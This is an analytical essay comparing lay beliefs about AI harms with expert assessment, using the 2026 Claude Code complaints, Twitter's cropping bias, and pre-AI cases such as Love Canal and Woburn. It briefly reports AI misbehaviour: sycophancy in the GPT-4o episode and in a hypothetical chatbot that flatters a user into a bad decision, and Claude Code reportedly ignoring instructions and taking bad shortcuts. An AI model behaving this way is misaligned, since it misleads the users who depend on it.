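# Popular knowledge of AI risks: how it spreads and how it compares with expert assessment

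## Folk knowledge, expert assessment and how to compare them

Popular knowledge of AI risks is what ordinary users believe about the harm AI systems do or may do, and what they tell one another about it on Reddit, TikTok, Instagram and similar platforms. Some of these beliefs describe real faults that no institution has yet acknowledged. Others are false, and a single complaint often contains both kinds.

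In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained online that it had become worse. Most meant Claude Code, a version that reads, writes and runs code by itself. Heavy users said that it ignored instructions, took bad shortcuts and made more mistakes on long tasks (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Many said that Anthropic was short of computing power and was degrading the model on purpose. The company denied this. On April 23 it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which confirmed that the complaints had a basis and traced them to three changes in its software. On March 4 it had lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before answering. A bug in a March 26 update repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and an April 16 instruction to keep answers short reduced the quality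 of its code.

The users were right that something had gone wrong, but it is harder to say whether they were right about the motive. Anthropic said it made the March 4 change because long reasoning made the program appear to freeze and used up too many of its customers' tokens (the units of text that a model processes). That is a different motive from a shortage of chips, but the explanation comes from the company being accused.

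Cases like these raise the questions of how such beliefs spread, how accurate they are, and whether they appear before or after official acknowledgement. The answers depend a good deal on definitions.

### Folk knowledge and folk theories

Folk knowledge means beliefs about AI and its harms, true or not, that people form and share outside professional or scientific channels. A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works, which a user relies on to predict or influence it. The belief that Claude has got worse is folk knowledge, while the belief that Claude gets worse when Anthropic runs short of chips is also a folk theory, because it offers an explanation. A user who holds that theory might, for example, save difficult work for quiet hours.

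Research on folk theories predates chatbots. Quartz, in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*, traces it to a 1986 study of home heating, in which some people understood a thermostat as a switch and others as a valve that lets through more heat the further they turn it. In the 2010s researchers applied the idea to social media feeds, whose ranking rules users could not see. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 62.5% did not know that Facebook filtered their news feed. These people thought they had missed posts by scrolling too fast, or that a friend had chosen to exclude them. A second study of 40 users, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, collected ten folk theories of how the feed worked, and later interview studies examined where such theories come from.

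In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues treat a folk theory's usefulness as more important than its provable correctness, so a theory that helps a user reach a goal is good enough for that user. The theories are often fragmentary, and the people who hold them care little whether they are consistent. DeVito (2021) adds that people build these theories together. A false theory can still be useful. For example, someone who believes that a chatbot "gets tired" in a long conversation, and therefore opens a new one, may well get better answers, because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once.

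Experts hold folk theories too. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) uses "folk" to describe a kind of explanation, however sophisticated the person giving it. His examples include the phrase "stochastic parrots", which began as shorthand in an academic critique of the scale, training data and social harms of language models. It became a folk theory when people separated it from that critique and used it as a complete account of what the models are. Lin finds a similar shift in academic publishers' rules for authors, some of which state without qualification that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking.

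Each of the six misconceptions also contains something true. For example, a chatbot's underlying model does not change during a conversation, but the product around it may store past chats. Users who believe that a chatbot remembers everything about them and users who believe that it remembers nothing are therefore both partly right. A fair comparison has to check both users' and experts' claims against evidence, since an expert's offhand explanation may be as informal as a user's.

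### Risks, harms and the statements people make about them

A risk is a possible bad outcome, judged by its likelihood and severity, while a harm is a bad outcome that has happened. Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, similarly defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar distinction between an AI incident, which has led to actual harm, and an AI hazard, which plausibly could and includes near misses.

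The comparison depends heavily on how serious a harm must be to count. Perset and Aranda include psychological harm under health and financial loss under property, which covers most of what users complain about. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is far narrower. It requires a death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A chatbot that encourages mildly bad decisions by thousands of people may never cause such an incident, although Perset and Aranda allow that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

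Risk and harm are also hard to separate when the harm is fear itself. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gathered 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms. It included posts about hypothetical dangers only if the writer clearly expressed anxiety, dread or distress, because it treats those feelings as harms in themselves. That is defensible, but it affects what a count of posts can show. Ten thousand posts by people who dread losing their jobs to AI would be evidence of widespread distress, but almost no evidence of how many jobs have been lost.

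It helps to sort statements about AI risks by how the speaker came to make them. A first-hand report can be good evidence that a problem exists, but it is usually poor evidence of how common the problem is. A fear about the future is a forecast, which nobody can check until the time comes. A second-hand claim has only the weight of its original source, however many people repeat it.

All three occurred in the Claude dispute. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, was a first-hand report. It found that Claude used to read several files before making changes but now edited straight away. The allegation of deliberate degradation spread from user to user, and Nolan notes that some of Anthropic's competitors passed it on too. Sorting posts this way is laborious. When Rowe and colleagues had a language model label who was using the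 AI tool in each post, it was right only 67% of the time, because many posts are too vague even for human readers to agree on.

### Who counts as an expert

Expert assessment means a judgment of risk by people who research, build, test or regulate AI, given in surveys, forecasts, risk lists or official findings. Laurenzo builds AI systems for a living, but she published her analysis as a dissatisfied customer. The way she published it makes it folk knowledge, though few of the experts in any survey would have been better qualified to write it. She lacked access to Anthropic's systems, and the head of Claude Code replied that she had probably misread part of her data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's reasoning from users without reducing it. Even with full access, Anthropic at first failed to reproduce the problem in its own tests.

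Studies that compare the public with "experts" define experts differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds that lets participants revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years or produced at least three substantive works on it. Of those whose employer is listed, 44.9% worked at universities and 4.0% (nine people) at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. People who choose to spend years on AI risk probably rate it higher than other AI researchers do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey, takes its experts from computer science, economics and the technology industry, and also surveys the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its experts do not include doctors, who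 are well placed to judge whether chatbots damage their users' mental health.

Members of expert groups also disagree with one another. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that policymakers treat computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers as one expert community. In May 2023, many prominent researchers signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Within two weeks, the UN Secretary-General cited it as the message of scientists and experts in general, although they were deeply divided.

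In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The questions were short-range, so the result is little evidence about how well either group predicts rare catastrophes. But it weakens the assumption that specialists' probabilities are correct and that the public is wrong where it differs from them.

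Each claim is best compared with the judgment of experts in its subject. Doctors can say whether patients are ill, economists whether jobs have disappeared, and engineers and safety testers what a system does internally. Forecasters can estimate the probability of an event, and regulators can rule on whether a company broke the law. Without this matching, a reported gap between "the public" and "experts" may be a gap between the public and whichever profession the researchers happened to recruit.

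### The parts of a warning, and its timing

A warning is a public statement by a layperson that an AI system is causing harm or will cause it. Its three parts need separate checks: existence (whether the harm is real), size (how large it is) and cause (what produces it).

Suppose a father posts a video claiming that a health chatbot gets the dose of children's fever syrup wrong half the time because a drug company has paid for those answers. Testers then ask the chatbot 1,000 dosage questions and find two wrong answers, both because it confuses the two strengths in which manufacturers sell the syrup. The father was right that the error exists, but he overstated its size 250-fold and invented its cause. The company would leave the error in place if it checked only the payment claim and dismissed his warning, and it might do the same if it believed him entirely and searched its contracts for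 a sponsor. Even at an error rate of 0.2%, a million such questions would still produce 2,000 wrong doses.

The size of the decline was the hardest part to settle in the Claude case. One of Anthropic's evaluations showed a 3% drop after the instruction to keep answers short, while Laurenzo had written that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Both can be accurate, because the 3% is an average over a set of test tasks and covers only one of the three changes, each of which reached a different share of users at a different time. The average drop can also be small when a minority of users bear most of the damage.

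Recognition is the point at which a company, scientific body, incident database or government publicly accepts that a harm is real. An incident database is a public catalogue of reported AI harms, compiled mostly from news reports. Lead time is the time from the first public lay warning to recognition:

lead time = date of recognition − date of first public lay warning

The figure is positive if laypeople spoke first and negative if experts or institutions did. For example, it is positive for the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, because users complained of sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it should not) before OpenAI withdrew the update responsible.

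The dates needed to calculate lead time are seldom clear. Complaints from Claude users looked like one long protest but concerned three faults that began on different dates. Users began complaining about the first soon after March 4, and Anthropic published its findings on April 23, so the lead time is at most 50 days. The limit is 28 days for the bug of March 26 and seven for the instruction of April 16. Anthropic had also restored the higher default on April 7, and counting that step as recognition lowers the limit for the first fault to 34 days. Lead time also depends on which institution's recognition is counted. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, draws on news outlets, so an entry there may repeat what users told a journalist.

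Lead time also exists only for harms that institutions eventually recognise, so it leaves out false warnings and real harms that every institution ignores. Average lead time will therefore make lay warnings look better than they are, unless someone also counts the warnings that came to nothing. Recognition may not end the dispute, either. After Anthropic's admission, Fortune (2026) quoted a user who still accused the company of having "gaslit users and pretended nothing was wrong".

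### Three views of what folk knowledge is worth

Writers disagree about how much weight popular warnings about AI deserve. Some argue that users notice harms first because they use AI systems every day in settings that developers and regulators do not see. Others argue that popular fears are distorted because the stories that spread best are vivid or alarming and give a poor picture of which harms are common and what causes them. A third view is that the public and experts weigh risk differently, so they can agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about how much it matters.

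## The view that users notice AI harms first

The claim that users notice AI harms first rests on their position and does not require them to be wiser than engineers. Users are close to the harm, far outnumber testers, use systems in ways nobody planned, and do not need the product to succeed. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) argue in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that ordinary users can expose faults that professional tests miss, even when they know nothing about the underlying algorithm.

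### Why users might be first

People affected by a fault can often recognise it when a tester would not. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches", an error that anyone familiar with a mosque or a synagogue could spot without technical skill.

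The argument from numbers is simple arithmetic. Take a failure that occurs once in every 100,000 conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 test conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 1%

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations should appear about 1,000 times in 100 million real conversations. If one affected user in a hundred posted about it, there would be ten public complaints. A company would need about 300,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once before release.

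This calculation underestimates testers because it treats test conversations as a random sample of real ones. Testers look for trouble deliberately, and one who already suspects a fault may find it in ten attempts. Users' greater numbers therefore help most with failures that nobody has thought of, and much of this advantage depends on users doing things that testers did not expect.

Users often notice AI harms first. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its exchanges with people on Twitter, who began using it in ways its developers had not foreseen. In less than 24 hours it was producing racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft had to shut it down. Tay is an awkward example, however, because the users who exposed the fault also helped cause it.

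The last premise is that users have less motive than a company's testers to overlook harms. The testers work for the company, which loses money if it delays a product, while users lose much less. This is probably the weakest of the four premises, because users can have their own interests in making a complaint, and academic auditors are also independent of the company.

### Sheep farmers, Woburn parents and AIDS patients

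The view draws on research on cases from before AI where laypeople knew things that officials had missed. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. On June 20 the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep from the affected areas. It promised that the ban would last about three weeks, but then extended it indefinitely.

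For *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne interviewed the hill farmers and explained why the scientists' predictions were wrong. The scientists had relied on studies of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium. Cumbrian hill soil is acid peat, where plant roots continue to take up caesium, so the sheep kept eating it.

Some ecologists told Wynne that they had spotted the error about soil and that the government had ignored them. The farmers had not spotted it, but they knew sheep. When scientists fenced sheep into hillside plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, the farmers warned that animals used to open hills would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists later abandoned it for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which local farmers knew was far too scarce.

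The farmers were partly right about the cause of the contamination. Many suspected Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex that had suffered a serious fire in 1957. Scientists insisted that the mix of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from there. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Collins and Evans's *The Third Wave of Science Studies* re-examines the case using a theory that distinguishes kinds of expertise and sometimes favours more public involvement, sometimes less. The theory fits the farmers well, because they had specialist knowledge of grazing but mainly a well-founded distrust of the authorities when it came to isotopes.

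In Woburn, Massachusetts, laypeople came closer to identifying a cause. From 1965 onwards, residents complained about the smell and taste of water from a new city well. One of them, Anne Anderson, came to suspect the water had caused her son's leukaemia, according to the journalistic account *Stalking Woburn's mystery killer*. The city kept the well and a later one nearby in use until 1979, when tests found industrial solvents in them.

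A state study in 1981 confirmed that Woburn had more cases of childhood leukaemia than expected, 12 rather than 5.3, but found no evidence of an environmental cause. Six of the 12 children lived in a six-block area that the wells served directly, according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study*. Residents then worked with Harvard researchers on a health survey carried out by trained volunteers from the town. The resulting paper, Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen (1986), *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn*, found a statistical association between access to the well water and childhood leukaemia.

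In 1996 the state's own follow-up also found an association, with exposure during pregnancy. Latowsky, in *Meeting Community Needs*, describes the relief of parents who had waited 17 years for it. She was an activist in the local citizens' group and her account is partisan, but it includes results that went against the residents, such as a 1994 state study that found little support for a link between the water and birth defects. The leukaemia finding rests on only 21 cases, which is enough to suggest a link but not to measure it precisely. The residents were not the only people to notice a pattern, since a children's blood specialist in Boston had seen that six of his patients came from the same six blocks.

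The sociologist Phil Brown called this kind of work "popular epidemiology". *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* compares how residents and professionals judged the quality of data and how much statistical certainty they required. A health department that demands near-certainty will rarely raise a false alarm but will be slow to accept a valid one.

The AIDS treatment activists of the 1980s and 1990s changed how American researchers tested drugs, but they did not discover an unknown harm. Their methods, according to *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995), were to learn the language of medical science, establish themselves as the representatives of patients, combine ethical arguments with arguments about evidence, and take sides in disputes that already divided researchers. Some became full voting members of the government committees that oversee AIDS drug development.

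Officials had treated drug trials as research, but for patients they were also medical care. *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, in Times Higher Education, describes an activist named Delaney who had taken part in an earlier drug trial. The drug cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet, and the trial ended early because of such side effects. He thought the cure was worth the damage and wanted patients to decide which risks to take. But Epstein points out that the activists came largely from communities with many doctors, scientists and other professionals. Their success is better evidence that laypeople can become experts than that ordinary patients notice problems first.

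### Everyday algorithm auditing and Twitter's cropping software

Shen and colleagues call the equivalent activity for AI everyday algorithm auditing, in which users "detect, understand, and/or interrogate problematic machine behaviors" during ordinary use. Someone notices a fault and tells others, and they guess at the cause and test their guesses. Ideally, the company then fixes the problem. Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases. Twitter's image cropping is the most useful here because several groups later tested the users' claims.

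From 2018, Twitter cropped pictures with a model trained to predict where people would look first. In September 2020 Madland, a white researcher, posted a screenshot of his video call with a Black colleague whose face the call software had failed to recognise. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, even after he swapped the two men's positions and posted the picture again.

Other users ran their own tests. One widely shared test put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When someone suggested that the software was selecting for his red tie, a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. People also tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs. One user pointed out that single examples could not establish a systematic bias. Another ran 92 trials with photographs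 from a research collection on a plain white background, and the preview showed Black faces more often.

In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (October 1, 2020), Twitter disclosed that it had tested its image-cropping software before launch. The company compared demographic groups two at a time, such as white and Black, using 200 pairs of faces for each comparison, and found no bias. But 200 trials give a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a small bias. Twitter conceded that it should have done more to anticipate the harm.

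Three Twitter researchers then ran a much larger test. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) used 10,000 pairings for each comparison, which cut the margin of error to one point. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the software favoured white people over Black people by four points relative to an even split, which means it would pick the white face about 54 times in 100. The difference was seven points among women and two among men. A 200-trial test would detect a four-point bias only about one time in five.

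The users were right that a racial bias existed, although the McConnell pictures made it look absolute. They had also reported that the software preferred men to women, but the larger test found an eight-point bias toward women. Yee and colleagues suspect that the model responded to contrast, since light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds common in their photographs. That would also explain why the trials on a white background gave the opposite result. They call this explanation speculative and say that it would not excuse the bias.

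Another complaint was that the software cropped pictures of women to their bodies. In January 2019 a user had noticed a preview that showed two men's heads and two women's chests, but this drew little attention. When Twitter tested for the problem in 2021, no more than three in 100 pictures of either sex had a crop centred away from the head. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, tested a narrower set of 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, with company logos behind them. Twitter's software cropped 138 of these, or 41%, to the body.

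This usually happened because the model had focused on a logo or an accessory. Neither study supports some users' fear that it had learned men's viewing habits from its training data. But the fault was common in one kind of picture that people actually posted, though it had looked rare in Twitter's more general sample. By then Twitter had stopped automatically cropping standard-sized photographs and was showing users an accurate preview before they posted.

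### What the argument needs

Twitter's users could see the harm on the screen, it clearly came from Twitter's software, and they could complain about it on the same site. The argument is much weaker where any of these conditions is missing.

Many harms are invisible to the person who suffers them. Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that one example can establish from those that need a comparison. When Google's photo app labelled a photograph of Black people "gorillas", that one example established the fault. But a woman who finds advertisements about arrest records beside her name has to search for many other names before she can tell whether the system discriminates. A job applicant rejected by software usually cannot make the comparison at all. People may also fail to recognise a harm when they see it. If a chatbot flatters a user into a bad decision, the user may think it gave good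 advice. Ordinary users will also rarely encounter a dangerous ability that a model displays only when specialists look for it.

The user must also be able to trace the harm to the system. Residents of Woburn could taste that their water was bad, but linking it to leukaemia took years of research. Someone who becomes depressed after months of talking to a chatbot has the same difficulty, because depression has many other possible causes.

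Finally, people must be able to speak about the harms they notice and be heard. The Cumbrian farmers did not mention their suspicions of Sellafield in media interviews, partly because relatives and neighbours worked there. Guests on the travel site Booking.com who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site still calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. They could tell one another only through hotel reviews, and the problem received little publicity.

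### Whether the successes are picked in hindsight

Critics can object that all these cases are famous because the laypeople turned out to be right. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that cases where local knowledge outdid expert accounts have become "favored sites" for research. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they began with high-profile cases they already knew. Woburn is also a single case, whereas American states received an estimated 1,300 to 1,650 reports of cancer clusters from the public in 1988 alone.

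How well known an accusation is also does not reliably show whether it is true. From 2011, small business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. The dispute led to nearly 700 lawsuits, all unsuccessful, and nobody proved the bias. A researcher did prove that Booking.com inflated its scores, but this attracted far less attention.

Defenders of the view can fairly reply that they need to show only that users find some real harms that testers miss, and that a handful of well-documented cases is enough for that. The argument from numbers does not depend on the choice of cases. Rowe and colleagues also avoid choosing famous examples by gathering Reddit posts in bulk, though they rely on what people chose to post.

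The reply does not show that a typical warning is likely to be true, because mistaken complaints can outnumber correct ones when a system is widely used. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 100 million conversations involved real failures. If one conversation in 10,000 left someone wrongly convinced that the system had harmed them, there would be 10,000 mistaken complaints. Even if every real victim complained too, only about 9% of the complaints would be correct. Genuine reports of the same fault tend to resemble one another, which makes them easier to pick out, but copies of a rumour also resemble one another.

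## The view that popular fears about AI are distorted

The opposing argument is that a fear can spread like a rumour to millions of people without any of them checking it, and the number who hold it is then poor evidence of the size of the risk. The fullest statement of this argument, Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), is about toxic waste and pesticides rather than AI. Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, wanted to explain why Americans demanded action on small dangers while neglecting much larger ones.

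### From a vivid example to a common fear

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples. The shortcut often works because common events tend to be easy to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Kuran and Sunstein report that people greatly overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution, which the news covers heavily, and underestimate deaths from heart disease, strokes and asthma. In the same way, someone who has watched a video about a chatbot giving dangerous advice will remember it better than uneventful conversations, which people rarely film.

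Strong emotion adds to the distortion. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) argues that frightened people attend to how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser 2011) reports that people given a vivid description of a cancer risk from arsenic in water would pay the same amount to remove it even when the risk was ten times larger. In another experiment, people wanted the same payment for accepting a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance of receiving it was 1% or 100%. If fear responds so weakly to probability, a regulator cannot tell from the strength of public concern which of two risks is ten times larger.

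Social media platforms influence which examples people have in mind, because they favour posts that provoke a reaction. A surprising or upsetting story therefore spreads further than a dull correction. Most newspapers and television channels had a similar incentive, since danger attracts a larger audience. The claim that a prompt uses a bottle of water spreads easily because a bottle is easy to picture.

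People also repeat fears to keep their standing with others. In a group hostile to AI, a member who doubts an accusation may stay silent, or even repeat it, to avoid seeming callous or naive about technology companies. Kuran and Sunstein call this knowledge falsification. The "Goodbye Meta AI" post, whose text supposedly stopped Meta from using a person's data, was easy to copy and showed friends that the person cared about privacy.

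Some of these habits appear in talk about chatbots. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) finds that people who post warnings cite other people's alarm as support, using phrases such as "check the discussion". They also string consequences together, claiming that chatbots will "kill traditional websites" and that fake media will cast doubt on historical facts. Other posts in the study are more specific and describe AI-generated crime stories that readers mistake for local news.

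*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) applies the theory of moral panics, which holds that in unstable times governments and news media direct public frustration at a visible stand-in. The paper cites early panic about the internet, which obscured more complicated worries about globalisation. On this account, a popular fear may be mistaken mainly about cause. For example, someone who blames AI for insecure work may be right that the work is insecure, even if most of the insecurity has other causes.

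### How an availability cascade works

An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which each person who expresses a belief makes it easier for others to call to mind, and so more plausible to them. People adopt the belief because others seem to hold it (an informational cascade) and profess it to win approval or avoid blame (a reputational cascade).

A simplified example shows how much an informational cascade can distort people's judgment. Suppose that people living near a dump decide one after another whether it is dangerous. Each has a private hint, such as an odd smell or a healthy garden, that points to the truth two times in three. Each hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Someone whose hint contradicts a single earlier verdict goes with the hint. But if the first two neighbours both say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own hint is reassuring,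 because two hints outweigh one. The same is true of everyone after her, so only the first two hints affect the verdicts.

If the dump is in fact safe, the chance that both hints wrongly point to danger is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the chance that both are correct is 4/9. If they conflict, the process starts again with the next two people. The chance that the neighbourhood ends in false alarm is therefore

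(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

Ten thousand neighbours would agree on a false belief one time in five. A majority vote among five people who had never spoken to one another would be wrong about as often, but a majority vote among a hundred such people would almost never be wrong.

Kuran and Sunstein stress that joining an informational cascade, as people do in this example, can be perfectly rational. They argue that for a cascade to start, most people must lack reliable information of their own, and people must differ in how readily they respond to others, because otherwise everyone would change their minds at once. The resulting consensus can be fragile because it rests on so little information.

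Reputational pressure makes the consensus harder to correct. People with doubts keep them private, and others mistake their silence for agreement. As sceptical remarks become rarer, the remaining sceptics wonder what they have missed. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set off cascades deliberately "availability entrepreneurs". These may be activists, companies or politicians, and most of them probably believe what they say. Their campaigns can also do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

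The article's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal there. It covered the waste with soil and sold the land to the school board for one dollar. A school and houses were later built in the area. In 1976, after years of heavy rain and snow, the canal overflowed.

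Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider the levels threatening, but local newspapers carried frightening stories. Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, noticed the stories in June 1978, went door to door with a petition and became the residents' leader. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who faced a close election, agreed to move 239 families. Scientists soon began to say the danger was exaggerated, but those who cautioned against alarm risked being accused of joining a cover-up.

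In May 1980 the New York Times reported on its front page that a leaked study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that the contamination posed a significant risk to anyone. They point out that tobacco, which killed about 400,000 Americans a year, prompted little more than health warnings in the same period.

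### Whether the Love Canal residents were wrong

The chromosome study lacked a control group, and a better-designed comparison with another neighbourhood found no excess of abnormalities, according to Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (2009). Their own study covered 5,052 former residents from 1979 to 1996 and found 304 cancers, 0.95 times the number expected from rates in the rest of the state outside New York City. Bladder cancer was 1.44 times as common as expected and kidney cancer 1.48 times, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. Their earlier paper, *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (2008), could not show any difference in overall death rates.

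The evidence on births gives more support to the residents' fears. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) found a statistically significant excess of premature births among children born there before the relocation. It also describes two studies from the mid-1980s that found more low-birth-weight babies in homes on wet ground, along which chemicals might have travelled, than on dry ground. Neither study found an excess in the neighbourhood as a whole, and wet ground is a crude measure of exposure. Even so, Kuran and Sunstein's statement that follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends was too strong in 1999 and is harder to defend now.

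Residents had noticed something similar. According to CHEJ's *Love Canal*, an account by the environmental health group that Gibbs later founded, the residents' survey found almost three times as many birth defects in the wet areas. State officials dismissed the survey, then confirmed its findings in February 1979 and told pregnant women and children under two to leave. The group is not a neutral source, and Austin and colleagues warn that the early reports of birth defects relied on volunteers who described their own families' health.

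Neither side considers the question settled. Gibbs dismissed the state's long-term study as a "final whitewash", and other former residents said that it left out many people, as Scott (2008) reports in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration*. The researchers also had to estimate residents' exposure before 1978 from where they had lived. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, points out that errors in such estimates can hide a real effect and that many of the residents were still young when the study ended.

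The residents were right that chemicals had reached some of their homes, and probably right that some pregnancies had suffered. Their fears of widespread cancer and genetic damage have little support so far. The case is mixed enough that Fjelland (2016) used it in an article called *When Laypeople are Right and Experts are Wrong*. Kuran and Sunstein say that their theory does not depend on any one example, which is fair. But a cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, so showing that people picked up a fear from one another does not show that it is mistaken. Finding out whether it is requires direct evidence, such as tests of the basements.

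Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, fits the theory better. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that it would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* publicised the claim, and demand for apples collapsed. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the group's figure. But the alarm began with a calculation published by a professional organisation, which worried parents then spread.

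### How the same process amplifies and mutes risks

Cascades account for fears that grow, but a theory of distorted concern must also explain why people ignore serious dangers. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, explain both with a comparison to signals in communications. News of a risk passes through a series of "stations":

- the scientist who assesses the risk
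- the institution that manages it
- the news media
- activist groups
- opinion leaders
- networks of friends and colleagues
- public agencies

Each station selects part of the information, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on an altered version. For example, a company might publish a safety report on how often its chatbot gives harmful answers. A journalist prints the worst answer, a campaigner presents it as proof of corporate greed, and a parent forwards the campaigner's post with a warning about the local school.

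A signal tends to grow stronger when there is a lot of information, when experts dispute it, when it is presented dramatically, or when it evokes a powerful symbol such as a mushroom cloud. The public reaction then has consequences of its own. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%.

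Stations can weaken a signal as well as strengthen it. Kasperson and colleagues list smoking, driving without seat belts and indoor radon, a radioactive gas, as serious risks that drew little public interest. People cannot worry about every danger they meet, so they ignore most of them, especially the familiar or undramatic ones. Institutions also filter what the public hears. In 1984 the EPA was under intense pressure over contaminants in food and groundwater, so it concentrated on those two routes of exposure to the pesticide ethylene dibromide. It knew that leaded petrol also released significant amounts of the chemical into the air, but the public did not hear about this.

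Kuran and Sunstein agree that cascades can suppress concern about serious dangers. In the dump example, there would be the same one-in-five chance that everyone would call a dangerous site safe. Shame can also suppress concern. They argue that if people treat women who report rape as promiscuous, fewer women will report it and the risk will seem smaller than it is. Users who are embarrassed about depending on a chatbot may also stay quiet, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is safe.

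The amplification framework only partly supports the distortion view. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk for society to distort, because they count effects such as lost trust among a risk's consequences. They argue that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, from which nobody was likely to die, still did great damage to the industry and to society. *Social amplification of risk*, a study of 128 hazard events, found that amplification substantially affected the events' social and economic impacts but was systematically related to features of the risks. Public reactions are therefore not random, even when they are out of proportion to the number of deaths.

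### Expert priorities and the deficit model

People who think popular fears are distorted conclude that governments should rank risks by expert estimates of likelihood and severity. An AI regulator would then spend most on the harms that experts expect to be largest, regardless of which ones were getting attention on TikTok. Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimate that better priorities could save 60,000 more American lives a year at no extra cost. They would protect civil servants from sudden public demands, and require peer review and cost-benefit analysis. But they would not leave every decision to experts, because they think citizens who have the facts right may reasonably find one risk less acceptable than another of equal size.

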